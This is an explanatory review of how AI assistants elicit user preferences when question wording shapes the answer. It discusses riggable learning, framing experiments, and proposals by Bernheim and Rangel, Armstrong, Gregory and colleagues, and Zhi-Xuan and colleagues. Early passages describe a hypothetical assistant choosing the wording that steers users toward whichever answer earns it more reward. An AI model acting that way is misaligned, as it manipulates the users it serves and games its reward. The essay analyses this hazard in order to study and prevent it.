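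*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent needs feedback after it acts if preferences can change. In the proof, the right action changes once, at a random time, and nothing signals the change in advance. An agent that ignores feedback can do no better than switch actions halfway through, which makes it wrong about a quarter of the time, however long the interaction lasts. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes only a few mistakes, in proportion to the number of times preferences change.

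*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tested an AI tutor in lessons where the student's preference switched between direct and interactive teaching at a random turn. The researchers had trained the tutor only on students with fixed preferences, but it adapted to the switch better than tutors that kept to one style. Satisfaction recovered at the first turn where the tutor could respond.

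Quick adaptation is valuable when a user's life has changed. But it doesn't help the assistant tell whether a new preference came from such a change or from the assistant's own influence, so it would follow both equally promptly.

Refusing to adapt can also do harm. In the model of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the more strongly an assistant is anchored to users' past preferences, the worse off the population is, though fast updating may offset the harm. The paper also warns that an assistant that holds people to their present values could keep them from experiences that would change those values.

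*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on influence instead of a ban. It measures how far a person's preferences have moved from a baseline and caps both the total movement and the movement at each step. The baseline can vary. In education, for example, it might be the effect of a human tutor. Whether this would restrain the email assistant depends on the baseline and the cap. If the baseline is an even split and the cap is 20 percentage points, both wordings are within the limit, because 70% and 30% are each 20 points from 50%, and the assistant can still choose the one that gives it more reward. A cap of 10 points would rule out both wordings.

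The economic model in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) comes closer to the problem of the saved note. In it, a person's past choices both reveal their preferences and change how those preferences develop, and what an observer infers from the choices affects what the person wants next. The paper proves that this can produce patterns of choice that no model with only outside causes of change can explain. So a record of someone's choices could, in principle, sometimes show that choosing, or the observer's inferences, had changed what they wanted, but other records would fit both kinds of model.

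### Influence without a motive

The steering in the two-wordings example requires an agent that gains more from one answer than from another and knows how to get the better-paying answer. Most of the experiments with people involved no such agent. Nobody arranged the stockings to sell the right-hand pair, and Ariely and colleagues gained nothing when students with high social security digits offered more for a keyboard.

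An assistant can influence users' answers even when it has no motive to. Suppose it earns 10 points for either kind of email. Both wordings then earn 10, so it has no reason to prefer one. But it has to use some wording, and its choice still decides what at least 40 in every 100 users ask for. Its learning process is riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, because the expected goal depends on the wording. A developer who looked only for a motive to steer would miss this.

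The agent doesn't have to plan for this to happen, either. A developer might try each wording on a random half of the users and keep the one that leaves people more satisfied. If satisfaction matches the points in the original example, the developer will keep the first wording, just as the calculating assistant would. This could happen even if the effect were as small as those in the randomised studies of asking. If 52% of users said "short" with the first wording and 48% with the second, the wordings would average 7.12 and 6.88 points, and a large enough test would detect the difference.

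The models also depend on a baseline that may not exist for a constructed preference. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI system influences a person if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. For an assistant's questions, that means comparing the users it asked with users it never asked, like the control group in an elicitation experiment. But researchers can find out what the unasked users want only by asking them something or watching them choose.

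The model's definition of a preference has the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about how that person would currently score each action. Many gamblers choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, so a switch from asking for choices to asking for prices could appear in the model as a change in the person.

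Experimenters can avoid this only where they know the right answer independently, as in the driving game. In a version of that game that involved chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded the question to suit a model in which people judge a path by how much it improves their expected score. With the new wording, the algorithm learned near-perfect play more often than with the ordinary question. A wording designed for the regret model helped only when there were more answers to learn from.

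## Four proposals for asking when asking shapes the answer

In the two-wordings example, at least 40 in every 100 users would ask for a different kind of email if the assistant reworded its question. A developer who knows this still has to decide what the assistant should write for those users. The assistant could keep only the answers that stay the same under every wording, ask small questions that influence people as little as possible, help people build a preference carefully, or stop treating preferences as the goal. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have proposed these four approaches.

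### Keep only what every frame agrees on

Standard economics takes a choice of x over y as a sign that x is better for the person. This inference fails when someone picks x under one wording and y under another. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a stricter rule, under which x counts as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame judged relevant to welfare.

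Suppose the email assistant can write a short email (x), a warm one (y) or a formal letter (z), and one user ranks them under three wordings:

| Question | User's ranking |
|---|---|
| "Which do you prefer?" | x, y, z |
| "Which would you rather receive?" | y, x, z |
| "Which would you send?" | x, y, z |

The user always ranks x and y above z, so the assistant can rule out formal letters. The order of x and y changes, so their ranking stays open. The two-to-one majority for x doesn't settle it, because the developer could produce a majority for y by adding two more questions about receiving emails. The assistant could keep showing both drafts, but it couldn't save the note "prefers short, direct emails".

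Bernheim and Rangel prove that this rule never overrules a choice the person made under a frame that counts, and that no other rule with this property rules out more options. They also prove that it can't produce the circular preferences behind the money pump. Suppose a student picks the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over a sure $5, and the $5 over the safe bet. The rule also depends on what the student would pick from all three. If the student picks the safe bet, they have chosen it while the $5 was available, so the $5 no longer counts as better than the safe bet and the preferences are no longer circular. Picking either of the other two would remove a different one of the three preferences.

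Bernheim and Rangel separate frames from real differences between options by imagining someone else making the decision on the person's behalf. A planner who has to give someone a red car or a green one can ask which they would choose, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. The order in which a salesman lists the cars is part of the act of choosing, so it is a frame. By this test, the position of the two drafts on the screen is a frame, but the death of a recipient's father is not. So under the rule, a user can want a different email for a condolence than for an invitation.

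"Which would you rather receive?" is harder to classify. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues argue that frames often carry information, and that some context effects are coherent responses to that information. This wording may remind users that somebody has to read the email. If so, their second answer is better informed than their first, and the rule loses useful information by treating the two as a conflict.

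The main objection is that few comparisons survive when there are many frames. If a comparison has a 95% chance of coming out the usual way under each frame, independently, it survives ten frames 60% of the time and 50 frames only 8% of the time. A single careless click is also enough to leave a comparison open. A reward model trained only on comparisons that survived would probably learn that a correct answer beats a wrong one but almost nothing about tone.

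Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices might become useless as a guide if every conceivable situation counted. They respond by proving that their rule approaches the standard one as people's inconsistencies become small. The proof covers people who always end up close to their best option, but not someone who occasionally picks a very different one by mistake. They also suggest discarding choices made by people who misunderstood what was on offer. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left because they expect traffic from that side, so their choice doesn't show that they wanted to step in front of a car.

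Somebody still has to decide which choices to discard, and the available tests give conflicting results. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, many about lotteries. One test checks whether people understood the options, another measures how confident they are, and the third looks for the same pattern of choices in similar tasks that have a right answer. The understanding test missed a substantial share of the poor choices in tasks with a right answer. The other two gave opposite results for small gambles. Pattern matching implied that people who avoid them are choosing badly, while confidence implied that people who don't avoid them are.

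Another possibility is to trust the method of asking that is least sensitive to context. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* compares the two methods across 22 studies. But its prediction covers only cases where an option's features track market prices, and email drafts and chatbot replies have no market price.

The developer also cannot ask users which of their conflicting answers to trust. Bernheim and Rangel point out that their reply would be another choice, made under another frame. Giving it priority over the earlier answers would need a justification, and asking users for one would raise the same problem again.

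### Ask small hypothetical questions

Stuart Armstrong, first author on the riggable learning paper, has a research agenda for combining a person's many partial and conflicting preferences into one utility function, which scores every outcome. According to the Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI system would do most of the inferring of preferences, and its designers would supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining the preferences.

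Some of the input would come from what Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions about a situation the person isn't in and may never have considered, such as "If a colleague's father had just died, would you send this?" A short question should leave the person's views mostly unchanged, whereas a long discussion might talk them into a new one. The email assistant could use such questions to find out when its note about short emails doesn't apply, before such a situation comes up.

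Armstrong expects people's answers to these questions to contradict each other, so his method must combine them. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes an imaginary agent with preferences about where objects go. The method weights each preference, groups similar comparisons, including the same comparison phrased differently, and builds the utility function from the groups. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it can settle a comparison even when the answers conflict.

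But a short question also has a frame, which may largely determine the answer even if the question changes the person very little. In Ariely and colleagues' noise experiment, one hypothetical question about 10 or 50 cents shifted the payment people asked for over the next nine rounds. The two wordings of the email question are both short, and they can produce different answers without changing the user's values. Keeping questions small therefore protects better against persuasion than against framing.

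Armstrong replies in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that the answers will contradict each other more than answers to ordinary questions do, but not at random, and that the pattern of contradictions is informative. This is correct but incomplete. If a user chooses the short email under nine phrasings and the warm one only when the question mentions grief, the assistant can learn from the exception that grief matters to the user's choice.

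The pattern is less helpful when it depends on which phrasings the designers included. Suppose 70% of users choose short emails when a question draws attention to the sender's time, and 30% do when it draws attention to the reader's feelings. If the designers write six questions about the sender's time and two about the reader's feelings, and weight all eight equally, 60% of the answers will favour short emails. If they write two and six, 40% will. The agenda makes this decision explicit, but the designers still have to make it. The system has no independent record of the user's real preference to check the result against.

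An AI system could also predict people's answers instead of asking, which would avoid influencing their preferences. But a developer can check those predictions only by asking people at least some of the questions.

### Build the preference with care

The third proposal is to accept that a question helps people make up their minds, and to design it so that they do this well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, developed this approach for surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect, say, a lake or clean air. Courts and agencies use the answers to put a price on pollution. Gregory and colleagues argue that people often care deeply about these things but have no dollar figure in mind, so the survey creates one. They compare the survey designer's job to that of an architect, who builds something new, rather than that of an archaeologist, who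 uncovers what is already there.

They cite an earlier experiment in which people rated how serious a death from a given cause is for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 of the standard and the second at 0.89, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.94. The groups largely agreed on which deaths were more serious, but the dollar values depended almost entirely on the standard.

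Gregory and colleagues would replace the single question with four steps:

1. Between three and ten small groups of affected people list everything that matters to them about the problem, and an analyst organises the lists into one hierarchy.
2. The groups score each item over its whole range, for example from 0 to 100, and say how much the items matter relative to each other.
3. The analyst combines the scores into a total and converts it to dollars at a point where the dollar value is known.
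4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see which of them change the result.

The second step includes many consistency checks. Someone who says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C.

An email assistant could use a much shorter version. Suppose a user says that brevity and warmth are what matter, scores both drafts on each, and gives the two qualities different weights for different occasions:

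| | Brevity | Warmth | Total for declining an invitation (weights 0.6 and 0.4) | Total for a condolence (weights 0.1 and 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short draft | 100 | 20 | 68 | 28 |
| Warm draft | 30 | 90 | 54 | 84 |

The short draft has the higher total for the invitation and the warm one for the condolence, whereas the saved note could not give a different answer for each. The totals also show how easily each result could change. The two drafts tie when brevity has a weight of 0.5, so a small change of mind would reverse the result for the invitation but not for the condolence.

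Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extend the architect comparison with a "building code", a set of guidelines for preventing common faults in how people construct preferences, such as avoiding trade-offs. Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, describe two of the remedies, making people consider the full range of each quality and showing them the weights their judgments imply.

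Carenini and Poole wanted AI researchers to adopt this code, but only for some purposes. Questions meant to predict what people will choose should reproduce the conditions of the real choice, biases included, while questions meant to help someone decide well should remove the biases. Chatbot training mixes these aims. A company that trains on quick clicks may learn to predict them fairly well, but they are a poor guide to what people would want after thinking about it.

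Carenini and Poole also warn against making the questions too easy. An AI system could ask a new user a few questions, match them to a group of similar people, and fill in the rest of their preferences from that group. Even if the resulting profile were accurate, the user wouldn't have worked through the trade-offs, so they might not understand or accept advice based on it. Armstrong wants a question to change the person as little as possible, while Carenini and Poole think an interview that leaves a person's thinking unchanged has partly failed. Armstrong's method suits a user who already has a view, and Carenini and Poole's suits one who is choosing a medical treatment for the first time. For an unimportant email, neither kind of interview may be worth the user's time.

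The obvious objection is that whoever designs the procedure shapes the result. Gregory and colleagues accept this, and say that every method of asking affects the values people express. They reply that their method leaves an explicit record of the process, so critics can see what people took into account. That is an advantage over a click, which doesn't record the reasons behind it.

But a record doesn't show that another careful team would have reached the same result. The analyst decides which groups to invite, and can leave out considerations that the law treats as irrelevant, such as who caused the pollution. When the groups' totals differ, the analyst can ask whether they would accept small changes that bring the totals closer. The agreement may partly reflect the effort to produce it, as with raters whom a company rewards for agreeing. Two teams working separately on the same lake would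 provide a better test.

There is little direct evidence that the building code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tried a training procedure based on the code with two managers of oyster habitats. The managers' weights appeared free of the prominence effect seen in the road safety example. A test with two people can show that the procedure is workable, but not how often it succeeds.

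### Replace preferences with norms

The proposals so far all target a person's preferences, but they disagree about how to find or build them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, criticise economists who treat biases as errors that hide a person's true preferences. They argue that these economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how such an agent would come to have consistent preferences.

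Removing a user's errors doesn't leave one true preference behind. Even with perfect attention, memory and self-control, the email user might lean towards brevity when thinking of their own time and towards warmth when thinking of the reader, because neither thought is a mistake.

This criticism applies directly to the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of a true score. It applies less to Bernheim and Rangel, who base their rule on what people choose and make no claims about underlying objectives. Sugden instead proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever those people turn out to want. For the assistant, that would mean keeping both kinds of email easily available instead of settling on one.

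Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues apply a similar criticism to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They challenge what they call the preferentist approach, which represents human values as preferences and aims to align AI systems with them. They object that preferences leave out much of what values mean. Calling an email considerate describes it, praises it and gives a reason that others can dispute, while a score of 84 does none of this. They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. If honesty and kindness have none, no set of weights can combine them into one total, which is a problem for the lake survey as well as for reward models.

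They propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit the system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. For example, an email assistant might be required to check before applying a preference from one kind of occasion to a more sensitive one. This would have prevented the curt condolence, whatever the user's click meant. It would also have given some weight to the recipient, whose interests don't appear in a record of the user's preferences.

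Someone still has to say what the standards are, and those answers may be no more stable than any others. In the Swedish moral survey, people failed to correct more than half of the general principles the experimenters had reversed. A company that surveyed people about the right norms for an assistant would face the same problem as one that asked them to compare drafts.

The best reply is that negotiating a norm differs from filling in a survey, because people have to give reasons to others who may disagree, and they can reopen the question later. The Swedish participants had nobody to argue with. In a group, someone might notice that a reversed principle isn't what the others had agreed on. This advantage is plausible, but the swap experiments didn't test it, and negotiation has its own framing effects, such as the influence of whoever drafts the first proposal.

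Norms also leave some questions to the user. An assistant can use a standard to decide when to ask and how widely to apply the answer, but a user declining an invitation may still have to say whether the email should be short or warm.

### Checks that a developer can run

A developer doesn't have to choose among these proposals before finding out how unstable users' answers are. Four fairly cheap checks would help.

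The assistant can ask again after a delay, with a different wording, and save a preference only if the two answers match. If 70% of users choose short emails over warm ones under one wording and 30% do under the other, at most 30 in 100 can choose short both times, and at most 30 can choose warm both times. The assistant should then save a preference for no more than 60 of them. If the two answers are unrelated, it should save one for about 42. For the rest, it can keep showing both drafts. The evidence for waiting is mixed. Shifts in people's preferences during a decision had disappeared a week later, but students who accepted a false political answer as their own still leaned towards it after a week. A delay probably helps more against a passing influence than against a false record the user has already accepted.

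The assistant can also offer a "no opinion" option. Survey results change greatly when people can say that they don't know, and *Preference Programming* warns that people who have to state more than they feel confident about may distrust the result. How the developer counts these answers also matters. Suppose 40 people want draft A and 60 have no view. A forced choice gives about 70 votes to 30. With the new option, the split is 40 to 0, and if the developer discards the other 60 answers, the vote looks unanimous and a reward model would learn far too large a gap. Counting each "no opinion" as half a vote for each draft restores the 70 to 30 split. The developer also has to store the number of people without a view, so that the model can distinguish 40 firm answers among 100 people from 70 weak ones.

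"No opinion" can also mean several things. Gregory and colleagues describe an air quality survey in which 35% of people refused to name a price or named zero. These people said on other scales that they strongly valued cleaner air, so they had an opinion but not one in dollars. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence because the options seem nearly equal or because they are unsure how a gamble will turn out. Some people may choose "no opinion" to avoid a hard trade-off. A short follow-up, such as "Are they equally good, or is it hard to say?", would separate some of these cases.

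When the assistant presents a summary, it can show the original record beside it. Next to "You prefer short, direct emails", the user would see the two drafts, the one they clicked, and the invitation they were declining. This should make an overly broad summary easier to spot, because the user can see it rests on one click about one invitation. The support for this is indirect, since none of the experiments gave people a true record next to a false summary. Wu's raters, who had no record of their choice, rarely objected to swaps, and several language models caught more false statements when their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. A record can also pull a new answer towards the old one, as the visible first answer did for Gemma, so the assistant should ask the question afresh before showing what the user chose last time. If the software has stored the wrong click, showing it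 could make the error more convincing.

Finally, the developer can leave a randomly chosen group of users unasked. This is the only one of these checks that measures the elicitation effect. The evidence doesn't reliably predict the result, because a survey question seemed to increase car purchases by more than a third, while the health trials with published plans found no effect. The developer can compare what the groups do unprompted, such as how long their own emails are, since asking the control group about its preferences would mean it was no longer a control group. Another group could answer the question but receive a random mixture of short and warm drafts. If users in that group who clicked the short draft also came to write shorter emails, the question would be the likely cause. If only users who received short drafts for months did so, they had probably got used to short drafts.

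Comparing two wordings in the same way requires about 2,450 people per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 52% and 48%. A company with millions of users can run that test, but a small one may have to rely on repeated questions and accept that it will miss effects of this size.
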